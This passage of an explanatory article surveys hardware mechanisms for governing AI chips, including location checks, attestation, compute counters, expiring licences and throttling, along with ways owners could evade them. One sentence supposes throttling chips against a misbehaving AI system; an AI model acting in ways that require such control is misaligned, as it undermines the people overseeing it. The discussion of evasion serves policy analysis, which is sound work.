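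Location checks are among the more advanced mechanisms. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip in 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

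Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide system and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100's existing security features could support the check, so Ansari rates the software version "near-term". A version built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering, still needs research.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to report chips found in unauthorised locations. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. The software shows that location checks can work when owners cooperate, but it does little about smugglers because installation is optional.

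Even a compulsory location check would not stop a developer in Beijing from renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would still be where its owner said it would be.

### Proving what a chip did

Attestation could help with this. Before a program runs, the chip calculates and signs a digital fingerprint of it. An outsider who knows the approved program's fingerprint can then confirm, without seeing the customer's data, that the chip ran that program. In principle, a developer could use attestation to prove that it ran a safety test, left out a prohibited dataset or stayed under a compute threshold.

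Cloud companies already sell a simple form of attestation. But according to Ansari, the H100's version doesn't cover jobs that span several chips, so it can't be used for frontier training. Nvidia has said it would add multi-chip support in a later generation. Ansari says attestation needs research before regulators could rely on it for AI workloads.

Researchers have also proposed that developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training. An inspector could then repeat a few sections of the run on a computer that both sides trust and check the results against the saved copies. Nobody has yet made this both secure and efficient enough for a large run.

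A tamper-resistant counter would let regulators check the figures developers report for training compute. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and software can access them. One published design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. No working prototype exists. Regulators would also need a way to add up the counts from thousands of chips and determine which operations belonged to which model.

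### Licences that expire

The same blocks could enforce a licence. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and a regulator would top it up with a signed message. If the messages stopped, the blocks would interfere with the chip's circuits until it no longer worked. A milder proposal from the research organisation RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. A government could then refuse to renew a smuggled chip's licence.

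Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. Ansari found no AI chips with a similar lock built in for governance, and rates the idea as needing research. Ansari calls a version that would run a large training job only after several governments had signed their approval "speculative".

### Slowing a chip down

A licence that switches a chip off also stops whatever else the chip is doing. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for ways to slow AI work while leaving other programs mostly alone. They had no modified chip to measure and instead used a detailed simulator of Nvidia's A100, restricting different parts of its memory system while it ran the calculations behind language models.

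The effect depended on the stage of inference. Reading the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic on the same data, while writing the answer mostly involves waiting for data from memory.

| Restriction, at the most severe setting tested | Loss of speed reading the prompt | Loss of speed writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Eight times the delay in reaching that cache | 3% | 80% |
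| One-eighth of the cache's response rate | 66% | 19% |
| One-eighth of the access to each core's local memory | 63% | 17% |

A controller would therefore have to combine restrictions to slow both stages. Each restriction would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements, which is negligible on a modern chip. Performance while reading the prompt settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond at the A100's clock speed. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds for the slowest case, but that appears to be an arithmetic error. Six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific computing, mostly slowed much less, though the limit on local memory slowed one physics simulation badly.

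These results make selective throttling look practical, but Ma and Forzani simulated inference, not training. They also assumed that nobody could alter the chip and that someone else would decide when to slow it down. An 80% cut may be useful against a misbehaving AI system on a fixed set of machines, but a developer with spare hardware could recover the lost throughput by using five times as many chips.

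### Objections and replies

Security features often have flaws. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors that researchers have broken repeatedly. Protections on current AI chips also rely on a cloud company to guard the building, whereas a governance system may have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner.

Ansari replies that protection need not be perfect. A company that wants to avoid paperwork has less skill and less to gain than a government with its own chip laboratories, so protection against companies only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A government could break into individual chips, but opening thousands one at a time would be impractical, and inspectors might find the damage. This reply is good for a treaty that allows inspections, but weaker for smuggled chips that no inspector will see, and it doesn't cover a flaw that someone secretly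 adds to a whole production run. *Beyond Training*, Ansari's companion review of controls on inference, rates none of its twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Whoever controls a remote switch could abuse it or lose control of it. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches, because hackers would find them. One reply is to require several governments to agree before anyone can use the switch, though Ansari found no detailed design for such a system. A simpler reply is to leave out the switch and rely on location checks and attestation. These only report information, so they would give an attacker much less power, but someone would still have to act on the reports to enforce a rule.

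Foreign buyers may prefer chips that Washington can't track or disable. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Supporters of chip-enforced rules can reply that buyers have few alternatives for now, since Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's chip development and very loose ones encourage evasion. Buyers seem more likely to accept location checks in exchange for easier licences than a switch that lets Washington disable their chips.

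New hardware features also don't affect chips already sold. Those chips soon become a smaller share of the total in a fast-growing market. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the roughly 20 million that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. But old chips keep working, and better algorithms let their owners do more with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. If they started now, the first chips with metering would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Location software could come much sooner, because it can use security features that the H100 already has.
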